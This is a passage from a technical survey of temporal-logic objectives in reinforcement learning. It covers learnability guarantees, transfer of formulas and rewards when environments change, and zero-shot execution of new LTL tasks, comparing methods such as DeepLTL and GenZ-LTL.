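Discounted LTL, which Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman introduced in 2014, keeps its operators in force but, as Littman and colleagues describe it, gives an "eventually" less value the longer it takes. If success at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ, the expected value equals the probability that a geometric operator with μ = 0.9 survives until success. For a single "eventually", the two logics then have the same optimal policy and the same bias towards speed. Discounted LTL also allows undiscounted operators, and a formula that uses them can lose the PAC guarantee. In 2017, Littman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet developed algorithms to find policies for discounted LTL in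 environments with random transitions.

### Knowing something about the environment

A designer who wants to keep the original LTL formula can give the algorithm information about P, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability. If the designer knows that any possible slip has a probability of at least 0.01, an action that can slip has less than a 5% chance of going 299 trials without slipping. After 299 clean trials, the agent can reasonably treat the action as safe. If the lower bound is 0.001, it needs 2,995 trials. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues that gives a PAC guarantee on this basis. But the guarantee no longer holds if slips on the floor of a new building are rarer than the declared minimum, and the agent can't detect this from clean samples.

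An agent that knows only which transitions are possible can tell whether an action could ever slip out of the good state, which is enough for the task "stay in the good state forever". Some tasks also require estimating probabilities. Suppose that at each step an action leads to the office with probability 0.0003, to a stairwell with probability 0.0001, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. If the agent repeats the action until it exits, it has a 75% chance of reaching the office. To estimate that chance it has to see many exits, and each takes 2,500 steps on average. Some algorithms therefore also need to know how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

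*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) takes this approach using what it calls the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly how long a finite trajectory must be to match, with high probability, the recurring behaviour of an infinite one. It proves a bound on the number of samples that is polynomial in this time, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. Its experiments suggest that fewer samples than the bound are needed.

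This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the recurrence time depends on P. In the two-button corridor, the robot has a 90% chance of leaving within 230 steps if p = 0.01, but needs 2,302 steps for the same chance if p = 0.001. A bound in terms of the recurrence time therefore grows as p shrinks, which is what the lower bound requires. The designer must know the recurrence time, or an upper limit on it, to tell when the agent has collected enough samples.

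An algorithm can also report how good its policy is, without promising a particular accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Pranav Ashok and colleagues that runs for a given time and returns a policy with an error bound ε. This relies less on the designer's assumptions, but the reported ε may be 1, which gives no information about the satisfaction probability.

### Learning only in the limit

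The weakest guarantee is that the agent eventually finds an optimal policy, with no bound on when. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm achieves this for all LTL formulas without information about P, and Le and colleagues proved that one does. Their algorithm works on limit-average rewards, and they use a reward machine to extend the result to all omega-regular objectives, including LTL.

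It solves a series of discounted problems with an existing PAC algorithm. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance ε is 1/k and the permitted chance of failure is 1/k². The chances of failure add up to about 1.64 over all rounds, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once the discount factor is high enough and the tolerance small enough, every near-optimal policy for the discounted reward is also optimal for the limit average. The algorithm therefore outputs an optimal policy in every round from some point onwards.

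When that happens depends on P. For the lift and the door, the discounted reward favours the door only when k exceeds 4q/(1 − q). If the door stays shut with probability 0.99 per step, the agent has to reach round 397. If the probability is 0.9999, it has to reach round 39,997, and later rounds use discount factors closer to 1 and smaller tolerances. Le and colleagues suggest reusing the estimates of P from earlier rounds, which would save samples. But the agent still can't tell whether its current policy is already optimal, so a designer who stops training after any given round has no guarantee about the robot's policy.

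## Experiments that change the environment and keep the task

The proofs about learning leave open how agents do in ordinary environments. To find out, an experimenter can prepare an agent in one environment, then move the walls or the obstacles and give it the same task. What a success shows depends on what the agent carries over:

- **Retraining.** The agent keeps the specification or the reward and learns a new policy in the new environment by trial and error.
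- **Replanning.** A planner keeps the specification and computes a new policy from a known model of the new environment.
- **Unchanged policy.** The agent acts in the new environment with the policy it already has.

Only the unchanged-policy design tests whether a policy generalises. The other two designs test whether the objective still leads to the right behaviour after a new policy has been found for the new environment, so they can succeed even if the old policy is useless there.

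### Retraining with a transferred formula

Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, move a simulated robot from a 5 × 5 grid to a 7 × 7 one. On the small grid, the robot earns 100 for each time unit it spends in a green region, for up to 25 time units. It must also return to a blue region every 8 time units, or it loses 800 and the episode ends. The robot is not told where the blue region is. The larger grid has two blue regions, and the robot has to keep returning to the same one. Episodes there last 40 time units, and the robot has up to 10 time units between visits.

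The method first collects 1,000 episodes on each grid and labels the long-lasting ones as good. It then fits a formula with time limits to the small grid's episodes and gets G[0,25] F[0,8] blue, meaning that at every step up to 25 the robot reaches blue within the next 8. For the larger grid, it keeps the operators "always" and "eventually" but refits the time limits and the region's boundaries. The new formula joins two copies of the original with "or", one for each blue region. The agent then learns in the product of the grid and a timed automaton for the new formula. It can start from scratch or from the old values, which the method copies from cells in a similar position relative to the blue region.

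Xu and Topcu also ran a test with two 9 × 9 grids. In the first, the robot had to stay in a green region for 4 time units and then reach a yellow one before time ran out. In the second, the regions were in different places and the robot had to stay for 5 time units.

| Agent in the new grid | 9 × 9: episodes to the optimal policy | 7 × 7: episodes to a first return above 1,000 | 7 × 7: episodes to the optimal policy |
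|---|---|---|---|
| No formula, sees its last five states | 834,590 | not reported | more than 2 million |
| New formula, values from scratch | 13,850 | 1,540 | about 6,000 |
| New formula, values from the old grid | 2,220 | 610 | about 6,000 |

On the 9 × 9 grid, the formula made learning about 60 times faster, and the old values made it about six times faster still. On the 7 × 7 grid, the old values gave the agent a better start, but the agent took just as long to reach the optimal policy.

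The figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage. The 2,220 episodes can't include the 10,000 that the method first ran on the new 9 × 9 grid to infer the formula. On the 7 × 7 grid, the agent without a formula can't tell whether it left the blue region six steps ago or nine, so it lacks memory that the task requires. No agent used a formula inferred from the new grid alone, without the old operators, so the experiment doesn't isolate what transferring the formula contributed.

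The quality of the formula mattered. When Xu and Topcu stopped favouring more informative formulas, the inferred yellow region spanned the full width of the grid, and an agent using that formula did not reach optimal performance in 2 million episodes.

The two grids in each pair have different time limits, so the task changes a little along with the environment. In both grids, a robot going straight slips to an adjacent cell with probability 0.04, and a turn fails with probability 0.03.

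### Replanning from the same automaton

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, learn an automaton from demonstrations and then compute a plan from it. Reactive synthesis means computing a strategy that completes the task whatever other agents in the environment do. In their main example, an underwater robot on a grid must avoid coral and visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the wreck first. From 1,000 sampled traces, the algorithm recovered the true automaton's structure exactly and its transition probabilities, which represent the preference, to within 0.02.

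The first plan went to the wreck and then to the fish. Watanabe and colleagues then moved the fish onto the robot's way to the wreck. With the same automaton, the planner produced a route that visited the fish first, which is also correct. This shows that the automaton can be reused, but it is a weak argument against reusing a policy, because if the fish were exactly on the old path, the old route would also have passed them and reached the wreck.

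Other tests made larger changes. In one task, the robot had to reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it got wet, it had to dry off on a carpet before charging. The planner reused one learned automaton in several new layouts and for a robot that could move only diagonally, and every plan met the specification. Watanabe and colleagues also simulated 1,000 runs of a version of the first task in which fish moved randomly. The robot completed the task every time, within the cost limits the algorithm had computed in advance.

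These guarantees require the planner to know the model of the new environment. The model has no transition probabilities. Each action has one result, and anything unpredictable counts as an opponent's move. A slip modelled this way would count the same whether its probability was 0.001 or 0.5. The tests therefore change which transitions are possible, but can't show what happens when a possible one becomes more likely. Replanning also takes time. For the game with the moving fish, whose product with the automaton has 15,626 states, finding the best trade-offs between cost and preference took about 18 minutes.

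Watanabe and colleagues say that learned rewards and policies are fragile because they are specific to the training environment. They didn't run a reward-based method in the new layouts, so their results don't test this claim.

A learned specification can also be too specific to its old environment. Watanabe and colleagues learned an automaton from five demonstrations of the charging task from the 2018 paper with the recharge-and-lava example. In each demonstration that crossed the carpet, the robot reached the charger one step later, and the automaton made this a requirement. In a building where the carpet and the charger are further apart, a wet robot that dried off on the carpet could never satisfy it. They note that more demonstrations would correct the mistake. For the tests in new layouts, they chose an automaton whose probabilities were close to the true ones, which a designer who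 doesn't know the true automaton couldn't do.

### Running the old policy in unseen layouts

Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) test an unchanged policy in *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*. Their simulated wheeled robot moves in continuous space with slight motor noise and chooses among 23 combinations of speed and turning rate. It must visit several regions and avoid cylindrical obstacles.

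The policy is a neural network that takes as input the robot's position and direction, the distance and angle to each of the two nearest obstacles, and the state of a Rabin automaton for the LTL formula. The distances and angles might let it cope with an obstacle in a new place. The network trains in four layouts and then runs in four others, where the obstacles have different sizes and positions.

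The paper's main proposal is an exploration method in which the robot sometimes takes an action during training that should bring it closer to a region it needs to visit next, according to the automaton. A second network, trained beforehand, picks that action. Wang and colleagues compare this method with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) that learn on the same product MDP with the same rewards.

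Each policy was tested from 120 random starting states. A run of 500 steps counted as a success if it reached accepting states of the automaton at least twice without violating the formula.

| Task | Obstacles | Success in training layouts | Success in unseen layouts | Standard algorithms in unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three regions in any order | 10 to 12 | 72.5% | 63% | almost 0% |
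| Visit four regions, one of them only after another | 3 to 5 | 70.8% | 62.5% | DQN 22.5%, others 0% |
| As above, but keep returning to two of the regions | 3 to 5 | 88.3% | 42.5% | 0% |

In a fourth, easier case, with three regions and 3 to 5 obstacles, SAC did best, and every method lost about 10% in the unseen layouts. The loss was similar in the first two rows of the table, but it was 46 percentage points in the last, so the policy that did best in its training layouts did worst in new ones. The formula meant the same in both sets of layouts, which shows that a policy can transfer poorly even when its specification transfers.

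Some of the loss may come from harder test layouts. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy in those layouts, which would have shown how much success was possible there. The experiment also doesn't compare logic with ordinary rewards, since all the methods used the same automaton and rewards. Wang and colleagues didn't try to make those rewards equivalent to the satisfaction probability.

The changes were fairly narrow. The policy's inputs don't include the positions of the target regions, so it could not have followed a region that moved. The motor noise also stayed the same. An obstacle is a labelled region in the formula, so moving one changes the labelling function, as removing a charging tile does, but not the robot's dynamics. Wang and colleagues also provide videos of hardware demonstrations, which show that the controller can run on a physical robot but not how often it succeeds.

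### Markov rewards built to transfer

Researchers who infer Markov rewards from behaviour have worked on the same problem for years, and they have a precise account of why a reward fails to transfer. It is easiest to see for agents that maximise reward plus the randomness (entropy) of their own actions, because such agents have a unique optimal policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, start from a known result about them. If π is the observed policy, a reward explains it exactly when it has the form

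r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)],

where t is the time step and ν is any function of state and time (set to 0 after the last step). Infinitely many rewards therefore explain the same behaviour.

The last term causes trouble because its expectation E is over the next state s′ under the *old* transition probabilities P, which builds those probabilities into the reward. Suppose an action leads to a hall with probability 0.9 and to a stairwell with probability 0.1, and that ν is 0 in the hall and 10 in the stairwell. With γ = 0.9, the action's reward includes −0.9 × 1 = −0.9. If the stairwell becomes as likely as the hall, that term would have to be −4.5 to stay neutral, but it is still −0.9, so the reward overvalues the action by 3.6. Potential-based shaping avoids this error because it uses the state that actually follows.

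One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state. The right-hand side of the formula must then be the same for every action, which rules out most choices of ν. The best-known example is the adversarial method of Fu, Luo and Levine, who defined "disentangled" rewards. According to Shehab and colleagues, it often selects a state-only reward to make transfer easier. But the restriction can exclude the reward a task needs, as in the pair of environments that Abel and colleagues constructed.

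Shehab and colleagues instead look for the simplest reward that explains the policy. They allow the reward to change over time, as when an agent gets thirsty and later wants to go home, and they measure simplicity by how few basic reward tables can be mixed to produce the tables for all the time steps. Such a reward depends on history only through the current time step, so it can't express "coffee, then office" when the robot chooses the timing.

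They learned rewards on an open 5 × 5 grid and then computed the best policies for them on two altered grids. One had barriers between some cells. The other had sticky cells, where any action leaves the agent in place with probability 0.8. The score is the log-likelihood that each policy gives to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, so closer to zero is better:

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
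|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward in the new grid | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Best for the reward learned by Shehab and colleagues | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Best for a reward from an earlier time-varying method | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Best for a learned reward that is constant over time | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The new method closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the best one on the grid with barriers, and 73% on the grid with sticky cells. In three of the four other cases, a policy recomputed from a learned reward matched the right behaviour less well than the old policy did. A poorly identified reward can therefore transfer worse than the behaviour it was learned from. Both weaker methods learn state-only rewards, so that restriction isn't enough to ensure good transfer, although they also differ from the new method in other ways.

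In the transfer test, all the methods received the exact original policy, which nobody has in practice. In a separate experiment on detecting when the reward changes, Shehab and colleagues' algorithm found about one of the five changes with 200,000 trajectories and needed 8 million to find all five reliably.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, rely on variety in the training environments. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as "on lava" or "distance to the goal", and the agent must learn the weights. A teacher who knows the true weights gives feedback by demonstrating, comparing trajectories, correcting them or stopping them early. From each piece of feedback, the agent learns that one trajectory is at least as good as another, which gives a linear inequality on the weights.

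They prove that a single environment can leave the weights ambiguous even after unlimited feedback. For instance, trajectories in a building without lava can't differ in their contact with lava, so feedback on them can't reveal its weight. Adding feedback from a second building that has lava can resolve this. The problem in the recharge example is a specific case of this ambiguity.

Larian and colleagues' algorithm lists the inequalities that the training environments can provide. It picks a small set of environments that covers the list, then a small set of feedback within them. They tested it on 50 layouts of a 6 × 6 grid and 50 layouts of a lava grid, and held out 10 of each. They measured regret, the true reward an agent loses in a new layout by following the learned reward instead of the true one. For all four kinds of feedback, regret was zero on the plain grid and close to zero on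 the lava grid. The same amount of feedback drawn at random from the environments left noticeable regret. The algorithm needed about 4 to 12 layouts on average.

This is good evidence that a Markov reward can work in many environments if its designer chooses the training environments well. But Larian and colleagues built the task so that a correct Markov reward exists, and the agent computes a new policy for each held-out layout. The held-out layouts are also the same kind as the training ones, and moves are deterministic, so the slip probability never varies.

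### The comparison these studies leave out

A direct test of the claim that logic carries over better would change only the transition probabilities and compare a temporal objective with a tuned Markov reward. None of these five studies does this. The sticky-cell experiment by Shehab and colleagues comes closest, because it changes the transition probabilities and keeps the layout, but it compares one learned reward with another.

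A direct test would tune a penalty at one slip probability, raise that probability, recompute the best policy for the penalty and for the formula, and compare how often each policy completes the task. It would also need a tuned reward defined on the product of the environment and the automaton, to separate the effect of logic from that of memory. Running the old policies unchanged would show how much of any difference comes from recomputing them. Arithmetic already gives the answer for the small slip example, so the experiment would mainly show how often the same result occurs in layouts that weren't designed to cause trouble.

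### What has to stay the same

All of these designs assume that the propositions used to define the task still apply in the new environment. Wang and colleagues assume that the robot always knows which propositions are true. Watanabe and colleagues include the labels in the model they give to the planner. Xu and Topcu assume less, because their method infers the regions again from episodes in the new grid, but it needs successful episodes to do so. On the new 9 × 9 grid, 19 of the first 10,000 episodes were successful, and the yellow region the method inferred was close to the true one but not identical.

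Markov rewards rely on the same assumption. The features in Larian and colleagues' rewards serve as a labelling function, and "on lava" has to be detectable and equally bad in every layout. Errors in detecting propositions are studied separately, but even a perfectly detected label can have the wrong meaning for the task. If "office" refers to a room number and the person who ordered the coffee has moved upstairs, the robot can satisfy the formula by delivering the coffee to an empty room.

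This assumption is easy to meet in navigation, because most propositions are about places, which a map can supply. The results probably extend to other tasks of visiting and avoiding known places, at least when the agent can retrain or replan. They are weaker evidence for robots that handle objects, because "the cup is held securely" is harder to detect and a change in weight or friction can make a familiar action fail. Watanabe and colleagues did use a robot arm to build an arch and to mix cocktails beside a person who sometimes borrowed a bottle. The planner dealt with the interruptions, but it already had a model of what the person could do.

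## Experiments that change the task and keep the environment

A household robot can't train from scratch for every errand, but it may not need to if its tasks are temporal-logic formulas, because new formulas mostly recombine familiar events and operators. For example, a robot that can get to each of twelve places already has the skills to visit any five of them in any order, which makes 95,040 possible tasks. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) aimed at sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks, far too many to train on one by one.

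Zero-shot generalisation means performing an unseen task with no further training. In the experiments below, the formula is new but the robot's dynamics are the same as in training. Several of them also place the regions at random in every episode, so the agent must handle new layouts of a familiar kind. The grammar determines what a new formula means, but a trained network may still act on it incorrectly.

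### Rewriting the formula after each step

An agent with a formula has to keep track of how much of it remains to be done. Formula progression, which Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza used for planning in 2000, does this by rewriting the formula after every step into a condition on the rest of the trajectory. Writing φ′ for the rewritten form of φ, the rules are:

- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds at this step and "false" if it doesn't.
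- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

"And", "or" and "not" stay in place while the rules rewrite their parts. For "eventually a, and after that eventually b", a trajectory might go like this:

| What holds at this step | Formula before | After the rules | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | F(a ∧ F b) | (false ∧ F b) ∨ F(a ∧ F b) | F(a ∧ F b) |
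| b | F(a ∧ F b) | (false ∧ true) ∨ F(a ∧ F b) | F(a ∧ F b) |
| a | F(a ∧ F b) | (true ∧ F b) ∨ F(a ∧ F b) | F b |
| b | F b | true ∨ F b | true |

The early b changes nothing because a hasn't happened yet. In the third row, the formula simplifies to F b because any trajectory that satisfies F(a ∧ F b) also satisfies F b. If the agent permanently violates a rule, for example by entering a bad state under ¬bad U goal, the formula becomes "false". The remaining formula therefore serves the same purpose as an automaton's state, and a reward for completing the task is Markovian again once the agent observes this formula.

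LTL2Action gives the remaining formula to a graph neural network as a tree, with operators at the branches and propositions at the leaves. Each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, and the network turns the tree into a short list of numbers. The policy takes this list as input along with the agent's observations. The formula network can train beforehand in a game without space or movement, in which the agent only picks the proposition that becomes true next.

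Progression limits the method to tasks that end. For example, the formula G F gate describes a patrol that keeps returning to a gate. It progresses to itself at every step, so it never becomes "true", however well the patrol goes.

LTL2Action is now mainly of historical interest. Later methods outperform it by a wide margin on complex formulas. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, tried training it on more varied formulas, but the complex ones made it worse, so they used fairly simple ones instead.

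### Cutting old policies into skills

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) trains policies for a few formulas and splits them into reusable skills, without using a network that interprets formulas. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch wood and, separately, to fetch an axe. It can do the new task "axe, then wood", F(axe ∧ F wood), by running one policy after the other. But this could fail for "wood, but none before the axe", F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), because the robot's usual path to the axe may cross a cell with wood in it.

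To prevent this, each skill comes with a condition that holds while it runs and another that holds when it ends, such as "no wood" and "at the axe". The method finds these by running each trained policy from every cell of the map and recording which transition of the old task's reward machine it causes. Given a new formula, it then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds the reward machine for the formula.
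2. It deletes every transition that no skill can make safely.
3. It looks for paths from the current machine state to success, and runs the skill most likely to make the next transition on one of them.
4. If a skill fails to change the machine state, it tries another, and if none is left it stops.

A strict version of the safety test requires a skill's conditions to guarantee those of the transition. A relaxed version requires only that the two sets of conditions be compatible and that nothing the skill's conditions allow would violate the formula. The relaxed test lets the agent complete more tasks.

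Liu and colleagues tested the method on four maps of 19 × 19 cells with nine types of object. After training on 50 formulas, the agent completed over 90% of 500 new ones. Nearly all the failures were on formulas that forbid one object until the agent has reached another. The agent never violated a formula, whereas LTL2Action violated them about as often as a random policy. LTL2Action was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its formula network trained on the same 50 formulas, far fewer than it normally uses.

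The test formulas used the same templates and objects as the training formulas, so they were new combinations but not a new kind of task. Moves were deterministic, so a skill ended in the test as it did in the trial runs. On a slippery floor, the robot could still slide onto a forbidden cell. The skills depend on trial runs in one map, so a different map requires new ones.

Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room divided into 25 cells. In simulation, the robot learned to take a book to desk A and a bottle of juice to desk B. It was then tested on ten new tasks. Eight required delivering both objects, in either order, to any combination of the desks, which the robot could do by combining its skills. The other two required avoiding things it had not learned to avoid in either training task, such as the juice on its way to the book. For these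 it found no safe path and refused to start, as intended. The eight feasible tasks involve four events in a row while the training tasks involve two, so the skills extended to longer tasks, though in a very small room.

### Choosing among accepting paths

DeepLTL trains on random sequences of subgoals and uses formulas only at test time. Jackermeier and Abate convert each new formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and list the paths from its current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path becomes a sequence of pairs, each containing the labels the agent should reach next and the labels it should avoid until then.

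For example, (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue gives two sequences, one that reaches green and one that reaches yellow, both avoiding blue. A learned value function estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence from its current position, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimate. If a blue region lies in front of the green one, the agent should go to yellow.

During training, the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence of subgoals and −1 for touching anything it should avoid. Training begins with single subgoals and moves on to longer sequences as the agent improves. A recurrent network processes the subgoals one at a time in reverse order, so that the agent's next subgoal comes last and has the most influence.

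Jackermeier and Abate used three environments, each with its own training run:

- LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each in two random cells.
- ZoneEnv is a walled area with eight zones in four colours. The robot accelerates and steers continuously and has distance sensors for each colour.
- FlatWorld has a fixed layout of coloured regions that overlap, so several propositions can be true at once.

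On 16 finite tasks, DeepLTL succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 61% for LTL2Action and 80% for GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that trains a policy for each proposition and searches the automaton to sequence them. The gap was larger when the best order of subgoals depended on avoiding danger. In one ZoneEnv layout, GCRL-LTL's planner headed for a green region but did not account for the blue one it had to avoid, and it succeeded in 9.2% of episodes, compared with 79.6% for DeepLTL.

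The method also coped with sequences longer than any in its training, which had at most three subgoals in LetterWorld:

| New task in LetterWorld | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 12 letters in order | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Visit 6 letters in order, avoiding another letter before each | 13% | 62% | 95% |

Long sequences of subgoals are hard even when the agent is familiar with each subgoal. If it completes each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes twelve in a row only 89% of the time.

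A formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a deeply nested formula whose automaton has 656 states, but 82% of the time on the short formula ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which forbids five letters. When a formula can be satisfied in many ways, the agent can pick an easy one, whereas the five forbidden letters occupy ten of the 49 cells.

On tasks that never end, such as returning to blue and green forever, DeepLTL completed 1.3 to 2.6 times as many rounds per episode as GCRL-LTL. However, its objective discounts every step and so differs from the satisfaction probability, because Jackermeier and Abate want the agent to finish quickly even if this makes success slightly less likely. They describe a variant that discounts only visits to accepting states, but leave testing it to future work.

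### Encoding the whole automaton

Another approach gives the policy a numerical summary of the entire automaton. In RAD-embeddings (2024), Beyazit Yalcinkaya and colleagues first train a graph neural network to summarise randomly generated finite automata, then train a policy to act on the summaries. Since these automata describe finite sequences, the method can't handle tasks that never end.

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with RAD-embeddings in ZoneEnv. Success rates were similar for automata with up to eight states, though DeepLTL usually needed far fewer steps. On two automata with 15 and 19 states, the success rate of RAD-embeddings fell to 65% and 66%, while DeepLTL's stayed at 92% and 94%. A likely reason is that a large automaton may be unlike anything in training even if each path through it is ordinary, and DeepLTL's policy only ever receives one path.

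### One subgoal at a time

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, go further and give the policy only the next subgoal. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also extracts subgoals from a Büchi automaton, but it trains on single pairs, each made up of a target to reach and a set of things to avoid. LetterWorld's twelve letters give 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 such pairs, and about 15 trillion sequences of three pairs. A policy that depends only on the current pair has much less to learn, and it never receives a sequence of unfamiliar length, even when the formula is long.

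GenZ-LTL also treats the things to avoid as a hard constraint, because with a penalty of −1, discounting can still favour a short, risky route over a safe detour. It learns a separate value for the worst violation ahead and searches for the fastest policy among those that avoid violations wherever possible. The networks only approximate this constraint, so some violations remain.

The method also simplifies what the robot senses. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. Once the subgoal is "reach blue, avoid green and yellow", the method merges these into one set for what to reach and one for what to avoid, so the policy no longer receives colour names. If green is 3 metres away in some direction and yellow is 2, the merged "avoid" reading in that direction is 2 metres.

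Guo and colleagues re-ran the earlier methods for comparison. The table gives average success rates, with violation rates in brackets. In each environment, four formulas come from the DeepLTL paper, and four new ones are longer and forbid more:

| Method | LetterWorld, earlier formulas | LetterWorld, new formulas | ZoneEnv, earlier formulas | ZoneEnv, new formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62% (7%) | 24% (20%) | 57% (17%) | 12% (17%) |
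| GCRL-LTL | 87% (3%) | 65% (11%) | 88% (5%) | 70% (9%) |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% (4%) | 82% (7%) | 94% (4%) | 70% (0%) |
| DeepLTL | 87% (0%) | 76% (1%) | 91% (4%) | 87% (3%) |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% (0%) | 95% (0%) | 99% (1%) | 98% (1%) |

DeepLTL's 87% on the earlier LetterWorld formulas is well below the 99% that Jackermeier and Abate reported for the same four. Jackermeier and Abate sampled moves from the policy's learned probabilities, whereas Guo and colleagues made the policy deterministic. Hardly any of the failures in the re-run were violations, so the agent mostly ran out of time, perhaps because it was stuck in a loop that an occasional random move would have broken. Guo and colleagues object that random moves also make violations more frequent, which is a fair reason to prefer deterministic policies where safety matters. But on these four formulas, the choice between random and deterministic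 moves accounts for the whole difference between the two methods. In ZoneEnv, the two papers' figures for DeepLTL agree to within about two percentage points.

Guo and colleagues tested tasks that never end by running episodes ten times as long as those in training. One task was to keep returning to blue and green without ever touching yellow or magenta. GenZ-LTL completed 55 rounds on average, compared with 30 for both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL. It touched a forbidden zone in 7% of episodes, compared with 39% for DeepLTL and 37% for GCRL-LTL. Even 7% is far from satisfying the formula, which requires that the agent never touch a forbidden zone. If the risk per step stays constant and above zero, the probability of satisfying the formula over an endless run is 0, however small that risk is.

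The merged readings also allow a limited form of generalisation to unseen propositions. Guo and colleagues added up to six new colours to ZoneEnv after training, and the success rate on sequences of reach-and-avoid subgoals stayed between 91% and 96%. The policy treats a purple zone to avoid the same as a yellow one. But someone still has to supply a sensor for purple that works like the others, which amounts to extending the labelling function. Guo and colleagues say that zero-shot adaptation remains an open problem when a new proposition needs a different kind of sensor, such as one for the robot's speed or heading.

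"Unseen formula" therefore covers quite different tests:

| Method | Trains on | Longer tasks than in training | Tasks that never end | Unseen propositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | random formulas | yes, with large losses if there are things to avoid | not applicable | no |
| LTL-Transfer | 50 formulas, or 2 for the robot | yes, on the robot | not applicable | no |
| RAD-embeddings | random automata | yes, with large losses | not applicable | no |
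| DeepLTL | random sequences of subgoals | yes | yes | no |
| GenZ-LTL | random single subgoals | yes | yes | yes, with identical sensors |

### Logic, subgoals or the network

These results could be partly due to the logic, the splitting of tasks into subgoals, or the networks and training methods. All the agents compared receive their tasks as formulas or automata, so the comparisons can't show how much better logic is than other ways of giving instructions.

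Some results suggest that the formula's grammar matters less than the early work assumed. DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL are trained without formulas, while LTL2Action, whose network works directly on the grammar, does worst on complex formulas. DeepLTL also succeeded 96% of the time on a task that an automaton can express but LTL can't, which required an even number of visits to one colour before another. Logic mainly helps here by letting a program translate any formula into correct subgoals without human help, but a designer who wrote the automaton directly would get the same benefit.

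Splitting a task into subgoals isn't enough by itself either. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL both pursue one subgoal at a time, but their success rates on the new formulas were 65–70% and 95–98% respectively, so something other than the decomposition must explain the gap.

The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of method. Jackermeier and Abate replaced DeepLTL's recurrent network with a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, and kept everything else the same. Average success on six ZoneEnv formulas fell from 93% to 77%, below the 87% that GCRL-LTL scored on the same formulas. They attribute the result to the short sequences, for which a simple network is enough.

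Guo and colleagues tested their additions in layouts where a forbidden zone lay between the robot and its target. With the hard constraint but without merged readings, GenZ-LTL was already safer than DeepLTL, and merging the readings improved it further, so both additions seem to help. But Guo and colleagues didn't give DeepLTL either addition, so their experiments don't establish the paper's central claim, that giving the agent one subgoal at a time is better than giving it the whole sequence. The natural test would have been a version of GenZ-LTL that received the whole sequence.

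Some of GenZ-LTL's lead over DeepLTL also has little to do with formulas. When both methods trained from scratch on a four-legged robot with eight motors, GenZ-LTL succeeded 95% of the time on the earlier ZoneEnv formulas and 93% on the new ones, while DeepLTL succeeded 9% and 0% of the time. DeepLTL had handled the same formulas well with a simpler robot, so the formulas can't have caused its failures. Guo and colleagues explain that a headfirst fall ends the episode, and that DeepLTL's way of penalising falls made walking harder to learn.

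### When an early choice closes off a later goal

A policy that considers only the next subgoal is called myopic. At best this wastes time, as when the hierarchical reward-machine method always sent the robot to the nearer coffee machine. But looking ahead didn't always save time. On the earlier ZoneEnv formulas, DeepLTL, which looks ahead, averaged 220 steps in successful runs, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL, which considers only the next subgoal. On the new, longer formulas, DeepLTL averaged 505 steps and GenZ-LTL 409.

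At worst, a myopic choice makes the task impossible. Suppose the delivery robot must fetch coffee and then go to the office. One coffee machine is 3 steps away, in a room whose door locks behind the robot. Another is 5 steps away, and the office is 4 steps beyond it. With γ = 0.9, if the robot optimises only for "coffee", the near machine is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the far one 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so it goes to the near machine and never gets out. If it optimises for the whole sequence, the near machine is worth 0 and the far one 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so it goes to the far one.

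In this case, the agent gets no warning from the list of things to avoid, because entering the room violates nothing. The automaton correctly shows that only the office remains, but it is built from the formula alone and so contains no information about doors.

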